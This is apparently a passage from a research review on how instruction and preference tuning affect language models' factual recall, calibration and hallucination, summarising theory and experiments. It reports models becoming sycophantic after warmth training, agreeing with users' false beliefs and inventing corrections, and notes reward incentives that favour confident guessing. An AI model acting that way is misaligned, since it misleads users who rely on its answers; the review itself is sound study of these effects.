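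Grading also adds errors. A grader that wrongly accepts one in 200 false replies raises a low score by about half a percentage point, which is a tenth of the total for a model that scores 5%. If tuning changes the style of the replies, it may change how often the grader makes this mistake.

A real drop in score can also come entirely from losing lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows 30 of 1,000 answers and guesses at the other 970. If it has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right on a fifth of those questions and no chance on the rest, it will get about 19 of them right, for a total score of 4.9%. If it is then trained to abstain whenever it doesn't know, as Microsoft tried to do with its small model phi-4, its score falls to 3.0%. It gives two fifths fewer correct answers, though it knows as much as before. Its F-score rises from 4.9 to 5.8, because guesses this poor fall below the F/2 threshold.

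For small models, easier questions are a better test of whether tuning erases facts. A model with a few billion parameters would correctly answer a substantial number of PopQA's questions about popular subjects, or of those at Li's two easiest levels, so its score would have room to fall. Researchers could also sample the base model repeatedly and keep only the questions it gets right nearly every time, which would remove most of the lucky guesses. They would need to select the questions with one set of samples and measure the base model's accuracy with another. Otherwise, some lucky guesses would inflate the base model's score, and accuracy would fall on retesting even without any tuning.

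## What the training objectives predict

Pretraining rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to text, while preference tuning rewards it for replies that people or a reward model rate highly. This difference is enough to predict some effects of tuning on accuracy and calibration, although real training only partly meets the assumptions behind the predictions.

### Why a base model should be calibrated

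Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss. For each piece of training text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that text. If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, so confident errors produce the largest losses.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that this loss should make a base model's semantic confidence match its accuracy. Suppose that for each question in a certain group, a model gives its most frequent answer in 70% of samples, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model would have a lower loss if, whenever its confidence is 70%, it multiplied the probability of every wording of the top answer by about 0.64 and then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. This simple adjustment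 lowers the odds on the top answer from 7:3 to 3:2, which is a confidence of 60%.

The gain is easy to calculate. The rule changes only the split between the top answer and everything else, and at confidence c that split contributes an average loss of

−0.6 ln c − 0.4 ln(1 − c)

This is 0.696 at c = 0.7 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at c = 0.6. The model can make this improvement just by lowering its confidence on questions where it is usually overconfident, without learning any new facts.

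Nakkiran and colleagues consider rules that raise or lower the probability of every wording of a model's top answer by the same factor, which depends only on the model's confidence in that answer. They prove that, for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping replies into answers, the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its semantic confidence matches its accuracy, if and only if no such rule can lower the loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated exactly when such rules can lower the loss only very slightly.

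To conclude that pretraining produces a calibrated model, Nakkiran and colleagues need two steps beyond the theorem, and they present both as conjectures. They assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Błasiok and colleagues had earlier proved a weaker claim, which is roughly that if small networks can express a set of corrections, those corrections cannot improve the best-fitting network of a slightly larger size.

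The other conjecture is that the correction is easy for a language model to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can make "Canberra" less likely as a final answer only by adjusting the probabilities of individual tokens. To do this correctly, it needs to estimate at each token how likely the reply is to end in "Canberra", given the words so far. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the correction if those estimates were available. They do not prove that training will find it.

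In practice, the simplified condition is that the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, before it starts to write. It doesn't have to know the correct answer. If a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" in 70% of samples and "Canberra" in 30%, it meets the condition if it can predict those shares. Researchers can therefore test the condition without an answer key, by training a small add-on to output the distribution directly and checking how closely it matches the model's sampled answers.

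Short factual questions probably meet this condition, because the model has little to work out before it answers. Mathematics problems often don't meet it when the model reasons in writing first, because the final answer depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet. The argument also requires questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions.

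The argument doesn't depend on model size, so a small model that gets 5% of SimpleQA right could be as well calibrated as a large one that gets 40% right. Supervised fine-tuning also minimises cross-entropy, so a model could stay calibrated through it, at least if the developer stops before the model starts memorising the examples. Image classifiers are sometimes badly calibrated because their developers keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF or DPO, but it doesn't rule it out. Experiments by Nakkiran and colleagues mostly agree with these predictions.

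### Why a calibrated model still gives false answers

A calibrated base model can still guess. Text that begins "She was born on" almost always continues with a date, so a model will write one even if the woman's birthday never appeared in its training data. The model stays calibrated by spreading its samples over many dates, but nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum rate for such errors. They start from the easier task of telling valid statements from false ones. Half the statements come from the training distribution, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, by accepting statements to which it gives a probability above a fixed threshold. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors.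 They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and E the number of possible errors. For birthdays V/E is tiny, since each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution. Pretraining should keep δ small for the reason already given, because otherwise a simple rescaling would reduce the loss. If no pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, the classifier makes many mistakes, and a calibrated model must then write many false birthdays.

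How often a base model gets facts wrong depends on how many facts its training text mentions exactly once. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), introduced this idea, building on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear in the text only once, many others probably don't appear at all. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

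The full bound for birthdays subtracts 2/364, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N and δ from that 20%, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum error rate is below 8%. With 100 million, it is about 18%, before subtracting δ. The bound covers only errors caused by gaps in the training data. A small model will make further errors on facts that were in its training text but that it had no room to store.

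A system that never gives false answers is easy to build. It could look up a fixed list of questions in a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict ordinary text very poorly, and its δ would be large. Tuning a model to stop guessing therefore moves it away from the distribution it learned in pretraining. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude that we should expect aligned models to be poorly calibrated.

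Calibration there means a small δ, not agreement between semantic confidence and accuracy. A tuned model could abstain whenever it was unsure and be right on 95% of the questions it answered with 95% confidence. Its δ would be large because people write "I don't know" less often than it would, but users could still trust its confidence. So a rise in δ is not evidence that tuning has harmed the model.

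### How a reward can raise both accuracy and overconfidence

In RLHF, the developer usually wants high rewards without letting the model drift too far from the model before tuning. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the average reward:

average reward − β × KL(new, old)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of a reply's new probability divided by its old probability. The developer chooses β, and a small β means a small penalty for moving away from the old probabilities.

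The best possible solution has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another must not improve the objective. This gives

ln(new probability) = ln(old probability) + reward/β + a constant

or, equivalently, a new probability proportional to the old probability × exp(reward/β). The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026), which uses the same formula, credits it to the paper that introduced DPO. DPO aims at this optimum too, with a reward implied by the preference data.

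Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer in 60% of samples and a second answer in the other 40% on each of a large group of questions. Because the model is calibrated, the first answer is right for 60% of the questions and the second for the rest. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If the model cannot tell from a question which answer is right, the expected reward is 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second.

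Before tuning, a sampled answer is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the first answer by exp((0.6 − 0.4)/0.1), which is e² or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, so the model gives the first answer in about 92% of samples. Accuracy rises to 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.4, or about 58%. The first answer is still right for only 60% of the questions, because tuning added no knowledge about them. The model was calibrated at 60% and is now overconfident by 32 points, although its accuracy has risen by six points.

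The size of the effect depends on β.

| β | Share of samples giving the first answer | Accuracy of a sampled answer | Accuracy of the first answer | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 52% | 60% | 0 points |
| 1 | 65% | 53% | 60% | 5 points |
| 0.2 | 80% | 56% | 60% | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 92% | 58% | 60% | 32 points |
| 0.05 | 99% | 60% | 60% | 39 points |

Whether a benchmark shows the gain in accuracy depends on how researchers select the model's answers. If they take one random sample per question, accuracy rises from 52% to 58%. If they always take the most probable answer, accuracy is 60% both before and after. Cross-entropy loss gets worse, because the part that comes from the split between the two answers rises from 0.67 to 1.05. A developer who kept minimising that loss would therefore undo the change.

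The tuned confidence may still be useful for ranking questions. With two possible answers and β = 0.1, the same formula turns an original confidence of 55% into 77%, 60% into 92% and 70% into 99%. The formula preserves their order, so a user who knew the conversion could recover the original confidence. In practice, distinguishing 92% from 99% takes many samples, and different kinds of question may need different conversions.

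The example assumes that the model cannot identify which of the two answers is right for a particular question. On the questions used in tuning, the reward identifies the right answer by giving it 1 and the wrong one 0. The optimum therefore multiplies the odds on the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a sufficiently flexible model would memorise the correct answers to its training questions. The 60/40 calculation applies to new questions, if the model carries over a general tendency to favour its leading answer.

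A reward that tracks something other than truth can lower accuracy. Suppose raters slightly prefer the second answer, perhaps because it sounds more specific, and give it 0.1 more reward on average. With β = 0.1, the first answer falls from 60% to 36% of samples, and the accuracy of a sampled answer falls from 52% to 47%. If researchers take the most probable answer, accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. The information stored in the model may not have changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly warns that rewards favouring length and confidence over accuracy would push models towards detailed fabrications.

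Actual tuning runs don't reach the exact optimum. Developers stop early, reward models make mistakes, and some training methods leave out the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the optimum in the 60/40 case is to give the first answer every time. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

### When guessing pays

So far the model has had to choose between two answers. Whether it should answer at all depends on how the grader treats abstention. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −k. An answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

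p − k(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is greater than zero when p > k/(1 + k). With k = 1, as in the AA-Omniscience index, answering therefore improves the expected score when confidence is above 50%. The threshold is 75% for k = 3 and 90% for k = 9. Kalai and colleagues mistakenly list the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 in the preprint, but correct it to 3 in the later version. Penalising errors this way is a much older idea than language models; they cite a 1970 paper on pattern recognition by C. K. Chow.

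Right-or-wrong grading sets k to 0, so the threshold is also 0 and any guess with a chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models still guess after tuning. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, though its rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair reply with errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so Kalai and colleagues think the whole process selects for guessing.

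Using the same marks as a training reward would directly reduce abstention. Suppose the model in the 60/40 example initially abstains on 10% of samples and divides the rest between its two answers in the same proportions as before. With a reward of 0 for abstaining and β = 0.1, abstentions fall from 10% to 0.04%. A positive reward for abstaining would change this result.

The incentive is very weak, however, for guesses that are almost certain to be wrong. A random guess at a birthday has an expected reward of 1/365, or 0.0027. By the same formula, with β = 0.1, a model that abstains on 10% of samples when asked about an unknown birthday would still abstain on 9.8%. Benchmark scores hardly reward such guesses either. A model that guessed at 500 unknown birthdays would gain between one and two correct answers on average, too few to notice when comparing two models. Right-or-wrong grading therefore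 gives developers a strong reason to encourage educated guesses but almost none to encourage wild ones. It can explain invented birthdays only if the model generalises, carrying a habit of answering from questions where guesses often succeed to questions where they almost never do. Such generalisation is plausible, but it does not follow from the scoring rule alone.

It is also unclear how much benchmark grading affects training. Most of the ten benchmarks test reasoning, coding or following instructions, not obscure facts. Raters and reward models can give an honest "I don't know" a high score even if a leaderboard gives it no credit. Kalai and colleagues show that one way of reducing errors also lowers accuracy on SimpleQA. This gives developers an incentive not to adopt it, but the result doesn't show how strongly they respond to that incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*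 (2026) points out that the preprint attributes false answers to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, without separating the two in an experiment.

Telling a model about the penalty doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each SimpleQA question for four leading models. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than a system that always abstained. They overestimated their chances of being right, which is consistent with the 60/40 calculation, where tuning on rewards inflates confidence. The result also suggests that changing the grading will help less if developers don't also improve calibration.

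Under the proposed scoring, the test states a confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely do this, so the test is less like ordinary use. Marking replies only as correct, incorrect or abstained also fails to capture a reply such as "I would guess 1912", which gives the user both an answer and a warning. On SimpleQA, some guesses already lower the expected F-score, so the incentive to guess whatever the odds arises only when accuracy is reported alone.

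### What the theory leaves open

None of these arguments implies that tuning erases stored facts. The calibration theorem concerns how a model distributes its probability, and the abstention threshold concerns when it should answer. Under the KL penalty, a reply's original probability remains a factor in its probability after tuning. The model can still produce an answer that falls from 40% of samples to 8%.

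The theory doesn't guarantee that the model will retain facts. The objective averages reward and penalty over the prompts used in tuning. If none of those prompts concerns minor engineering awards, for example, neither term directly protects what the model has stored about them. Tuning changes weights that the model also uses to recall other facts, so some recall could deteriorate. How much depends on the network, the data and the length of training, none of which appears in the formula.

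Sharpening can also look like forgetting. Suppose a calibrated base model gives three answers in 60%, 35% and 5% of its samples, and the third is correct. With expected rewards of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and β = 0.1, tuning reduces the third answer from 5% of samples to about 0.03%. A researcher who drew 100 samples would almost certainly see it before tuning, but would have only about a 3% chance of seeing it afterwards. The researcher might conclude that the model had lost the fact, when the reward had only made a rare answer rarer. Sharpening cannot explain the loss of facts that the base model gave in nearly every sample, since a reward for correct answers should make those even more frequent.

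## Experiments on instruction and preference tuning

Theory leaves open whether alignment tuning damages stored facts, but experiments can test it. Researchers take one model, tune several copies on different data and ask each copy the same questions. The copies share their pretraining, so a difference in accuracy too large to be due to chance must come from the tuning. The cleanest experiments test SFT.

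### Training on facts the model does not know

Example answers for SFT come from people or other models, so some of them contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how training on such facts affects a model's recall of facts it had already learned. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model of undisclosed size, and short questions generated from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

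The team first had to find out what the model knew. They put each question to the base model under ten prompts with different worked examples. Under each prompt they collected the model's top answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 random samples. This gave 170 replies per question and four categories of fact:

- highly known: the top answer was right under all ten prompts (24% of the questions)
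- maybe known: the top answer was right under some prompts (23%)
- weakly known: only random samples were ever right (17%)
- unknown: none of the 170 replies was right (36%).

The model always named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind, for example, and never placed Benedict in Hubbard County.

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size, about 6,000 questions each, from different categories. They tested each copy twice on questions it had not trained on. They ran the early test when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, and the late test after 50 passes, when the copy had memorised every training answer.

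| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early | All test questions, late | Highly known facts, early | Highly known facts, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

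After 50 training passes on facts it did not know, the model missed 44% of the questions it had answered correctly under all ten prompts before tuning. Lucky guesses are unlikely to be right under all ten prompts, and nothing in the training set taught the model to abstain. The misses are therefore failures to recall facts the model used to produce reliably. An exact-match score cannot show whether the model lost these facts or only became less able to retrieve them.

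Training length matters because the model learns unknown facts slowly. At the early test it had learned most of the known examples in its training set but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples at that stage made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, removing them helped, and it helped more the more of them there had been. The team summarised the pattern with a formula fitted to results from all the mixtures and stages:

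accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer during tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. When half the set is unknown facts, the formula predicts that accuracy will fall by about four points as U rises from 0 to 0.5. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set fell from 43.0% at the early test to 38.8% at the late one.

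The harm also spread to other subjects. Gekhman and colleagues excluded seven types of question from the training data, and on these the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0. Memorising where obscure places are can therefore make a model worse at naming the founders of companies, though the effect is less than half as large as on the types of question in the training data.

The natural mix is closest to what a developer would use without checking which facts the model can already recall. More than a third of its facts were unknown, yet accuracy after 50 passes, far more than most developers would make, was only 1.7 points lower than with early stopping. SFT can damage recall, but in this experiment it did much damage only under extreme conditions.

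### Guessing or interference

Before these experiments, several researchers, including John Schulman, then at OpenAI, had suggested that SFT teaches models to guess. If the example answer places Benedict in Hubbard County and the model has no record of this, training on that answer cannot teach it to recall the fact. It may instead learn to answer questions about places by naming a plausible location. Gekhman and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits the spread of errors to unrelated types of question.

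However, the guessing hypothesis does not easily explain the drop in accuracy on highly known facts. A model that has learned to guess when it lacks an answer should still give the answers it has, so something must also have weakened or displaced those answers.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They repeated the experiment, again with short answers, on the 1.5 and 7 billion parameter Qwen 2.5 models and the 8 billion parameter Llama 3.1, and found the same pattern in all three. They trained the smallest model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, while it learned the question format, then fell about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%.

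To separate the possible causes, the team trained models on invented facts about two kinds of places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which the training data put in Greece, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The guessing hypothesis predicts similar harm from both, because both force the model to give answers it had no basis for. A shortage of storage space would also cause harm in both cases, given enough new facts. The facts about places with realistic names caused errors about real cities such as Milan, and these errors increased sharply with the number of invented places. A million facts about places with random identifiers caused almost no such errors.

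Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with old ones that the model represents in similar ways. Their argument is persuasive against the capacity explanation but less so against the guessing explanation, because a model could produce the same result by learning to make up answers about strings like "Loc_fcfb42" but not about Milan. Other follow-up work fits interference somewhat better than guessing. According to the literature review in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), models that have learned new facts become more likely to produce the answers to those facts in irrelevant contexts.

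When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted was 61.8% at both the early and late tests. This result is compatible with both explanations, because the new labels neither trained the model to guess nor required it to store thousands of new facts.

Two changes to the training method greatly reduced the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. One was to update only the model's attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which seem to store many of its facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned only 1% of the new facts but still got 93.1% of the held-out facts right. This method suits a developer who wants to teach a format without adding new information.

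The other change, self-distillation, let the model learn the new facts as well. The team saved a copy after one pass over known facts, then penalised the model for moving its output probabilities away from that copy's. The drop in accuracy on held-out facts shrank from about 15 points to about 2. RLHF's KL penalty works in a similar way. In theory, such a penalty isn't guaranteed to protect accuracy on questions outside the tuning data, but it did in this experiment. Penalties on changes to the weights were much less effective.

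### Ordinary instruction data

Real instruction data consists mostly of requests for explanations, lists and rewrites, with facts scattered through the answers. Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset, and tested it on short factual questions. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell, and by the end of training it was 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run.

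Compared with the untuned model, the loss was only 2.6 points, from 82.0% to about 79.5%. Which comparison is fairer depends on why accuracy rose early on. If the base model knew some answers but gave them in the wrong form, the starting score understates what it knew, and the true loss is between the two figures. The team measured factual accuracy at the end of training, but the model's replies to instructions were best after four passes, so a developer who stopped there might have lost less accuracy. Self-distillation finished 3.1 points above the starting score, and attention-only training finished 4.3 points above it. Self-distillation also gave slightly better replies to instructions than ordinary SFT.

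In the most realistic SFT experiment here, a very small model lost a little accuracy, and a modest change in method turned the loss into a gain. Drops of two or three points are also small enough that the choice of questions and the grading can affect the result.

### Preference tuning and longer answers

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed one model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, from pretraining through SFT and DPO. In their main test, the model writes a biography of a named person, and an automatic checker splits the biography into single claims and verifies each against reference text. The main score is the average share of claims that are correct. Unlike in a short-answer benchmark, where each question calls for one claim, the number of claims depends on how much the model writes.

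For SFT, the team used 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. For standard DPO, the SFT model scored several of its own replies to each instruction on how well they followed it, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers. A second version of DPO added pairs chosen for factual accuracy using a checker with access to documents.

| Llama-2 70B, biographies | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct |
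|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five worked examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| SFT, then DPO for following instructions | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| SFT, then DPO for factual accuracy only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% |
| SFT, then DPO for both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% |

The share of correct claims fell at both standard steps, while the number of correct claims rose. Standard DPO made the biographies about 22% longer and added an average of 11.7 claims to each. Only 3.5 of these (30%) were correct, compared with about 44% of the claims in the SFT model's biographies. The share fell because the tuned model filled the extra space with details in which it had lower confidence, not because it had lost knowledge.

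The same thing cannot happen when a question asks for a single date, so the loss in biographies is weak evidence that DPO would lower a model's SimpleQA score. DPO might affect the attempt rate, since a model that has learned to supply more detail may also abstain less often.

Adding factual preferences to DPO led to fewer errors than standard DPO, but still raised the number of wrong claims per biography from 26.8 to 30.3. The biographies were also longer than the SFT model's, though shorter than those from standard DPO. The full FLAME method also changes the SFT step. For requests that call for facts, it replaces the human answers with answers sampled from the base model, so that SFT introduces less new information. The final model gave 25.9 correct and 28.5 wrong claims per biography, more correct and fewer wrong than after standard SFT and DPO. It followed instructions about as well,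 and evaluators preferred its replies 51.2% of the time.

Standard DPO lowered factual accuracy on some tests but not all. On 241 factual requests from a general instruction benchmark, the share of correct claims rose from 38.6% to 41.6%. On a third set of 141 requests, it fell from 54.4% to 52.9%. Biographies of little-known people are probably hard because they call for details about people on whom the model has stored little information. When asked about the obscure Marianne McAndrew, the standard DPO model gave a long answer, much of it wrong, while the SFT model and the model with factual training both gave fairly short answers.

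### A 25% fall on TruthfulQA

Critics of RLHF sometimes cite a much larger effect from *More RLHF, More Trust?*, in which Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) report that truthfulness fell by 25% on average after preference tuning. The researchers tuned three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) and a Llama model (7 billion) on a public set of preferences for helpful and harmless replies. They first trained each model with SFT on the preferred replies, then with either DPO or PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF.

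The 25% decrease in truthfulness is almost certainly relative. The same summary reports a 31% improvement in recognising immoral acts, and in the detailed results the error rate on that task falls from 56.8% to an average of 39.3%. That is a drop of 17.5 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value. If the truthfulness figure was calculated the same way, a model that began at 40% would have ended at 30%. Li and colleagues describe the decrease as slight in their chart caption.

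The measure was multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which has four or five options per question. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%, so a weak model's score cannot fall far before it reaches chance. TruthfulQA also tests resistance to popular misconceptions rather than recall. Li and colleagues suggest that models agreed with stereotypes more often because the preference data made them more inclined to agree with users. A general tendency towards agreeable answers could also make models more likely to choose popular myths.

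The scoring method adds some uncertainty to these results. An answer counted as correct only if the model repeated the correct option in full, and the smallest base model failed to repeat any option on 8.2% of questions. In one printed example, the reply begins with the number of the first option and continues with the text of the second. Tuning could change the score by changing how often such replies occur, without changing the model's factual knowledge.

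Most of the drop in accuracy came during SFT, before either preference method was applied. The preferred replies in this dataset came from an earlier language model, and raters only compared each one with an alternative, so a preferred reply could still contain errors. Imitating these replies may have reduced accuracy more than learning from the raters' preferences did.

### Training models to be warm

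The most direct evidence that tuning a model's conversational style can reduce its accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used SFT to give a warmer style to five models that had already been through alignment tuning: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (32 billion), Mistral Small and GPT-4o.

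The training data came from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend. Its instructions were to show empathy, offer reassurance, write informally, use "we" and leave the facts unchanged. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the full prompts. The team trained each model for ten passes over the data but tested the checkpoint saved after two, because by then its replies were much warmer and further training added little.

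They tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA (medical exam questions), and on 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text. GPT-4o marked a reply correct if any part of it matched the right answer, so added friendly text did not count against a model. For the first three sets, the team excluded replies in which the model refused to answer or said it did not know, so those results measure accuracy only on the questions the model attempted.

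Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on TruthfulQA and 8.6 on MedQA. The average increase, after adjusting for model and task, was 7.43 points. The study's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which applies only to some models and conditions. TriviaQA is the only one of the four that mainly tests recall of short facts, and it showed the smallest increase. The models rarely refused its questions, so excluding refusals cannot explain much of the increase.

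The team also added personal remarks to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, for instance that nothing was going right lately. Others stated a false belief, as when a user asks for the capital of France and says they think it is London. The preprint reports how warmth training changed accuracy for each model, averaged over the four tasks:

| Change in accuracy after warmth training, in points | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
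|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.2 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama 70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

When users were sad, the average gap between warm and original models rose to 11.9 points, but the increase came from Qwen and the two Llama models. For Mistral Small and GPT-4o, the gap was smaller with sad users than on plain questions. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the average gap. When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Model size does not predict the results well. The smallest model barely changed on plain questions but lost 13 points when users were sad.

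The warm version of Llama 8B had an error rate about 12 percentage points higher with sad users than on plain questions. A user's sadness cannot remove a fact from the model, so the extra errors must be on questions it would have answered correctly if asked plainly. The same applies to errors that appear only after a user suggests a wrong answer. Other replies suggest that the models picked up habits from the training conversations. For example, when asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral model apologised for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for a correction that nobody had made, and named John Swinney, who succeeded the man who resigned.

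Losses on plain questions are harder to interpret. MMLU scores hardly changed, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points. This suggests that the larger models kept most of their knowledge, although a multiple-choice test can miss a decline in the ability to recall answers unaided. Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but the error rate was still 6.99 points higher after adjusting for length.

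To check whether any further fine-tuning would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a cold version of the same conversations, with direct and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and condition. In the preprint, Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3% to 85.4% after cold training and fell from 78.5% to 73.7% after warm training. The two starting figures differ slightly, although both are for the same original model.

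The cold control also makes it unlikely that the errors came from training on facts new to the models, the mechanism Gekhman and colleagues studied. Both versions had the same source conversations and were meant to contain the same facts, so any new facts should have done similar harm in both. The control is imperfect because the cold replies were more concise and may have differed in other ways, but it is still good evidence that the warm style, or something closely tied to it, caused the errors.

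Asking for warmth in the prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect. When questions included false beliefs, a warm prompt raised errors by as much as 14 percentage points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B. But on plain questions, Llama 70B became 4.4 points more accurate. A prompt does not change the model's weights, so the errors it causes must be changes in behaviour.

Companies that train commercial models may balance warmth and accuracy better than this experiment did. The study also used SFT, so it does not show that preference tuning makes models warmer but less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues raise the possibility that raters consistently reward reassurance over correction, in which case preference tuning would have that effect.

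### The method or the preferences

Before building FLAME, Lin and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps show whether DPO itself reduces factual accuracy. They trained Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters on biographies of 500 people. In one of two setups, they sampled several biographies from the model and used the more accurate ones as preferred answers and the less accurate ones as rejected. After DPO, 41.6% of the model's claims about other people were correct, up from 37.9% after SFT.

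In the other set of pairs, the preferred answers came from the base model with access to retrieved documents, and the rejected ones came from the same model without them. In the preferred answers, 55.4% of claims were correct, compared with 39.1% in the rejected ones. Yet DPO on these pairs lowered the share of correct claims from 35.7% to 23.5% and raised the number of wrong claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. This is probably because the preferred answers contained details the model had never stored, so it learned to write biographies with that kind of detail and had to invent the content.

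The algorithm, model and task were the same, so the preference pairs must account for most of the difference. SFT results also differed between the warm and cold versions, and between training on known and unknown facts. None of these methods inherently harms or protects accuracy. Even correct training answers can reduce it if the model could not have produced them from what it knows.

The training method affects how much harm bad data does. Stopping early prevented most of the loss of accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, and self-distillation prevented most of it in Kaplan and colleagues'. Because of the KL penalty, RLHF and DPO may also damage stored facts less than long SFT on the same material.

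For short-answer recall, the evidence against SFT is much stronger than the evidence against preference tuning. Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. both showed that SFT can make models lose facts they had reliably known. *FLAME* tested preference-tuned models on long biographies, and *More RLHF, More Trust?* tested them on popular misconceptions. In both studies, the raters' preferences could have caused the errors even if the models lost no stored facts. Neither study tested whether the models also recalled fewer names and dates. Any preference-tuning method is still likely to produce more false statements if raters favour detail, confidence or agreement.

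## Experiments that train models to say they do not know

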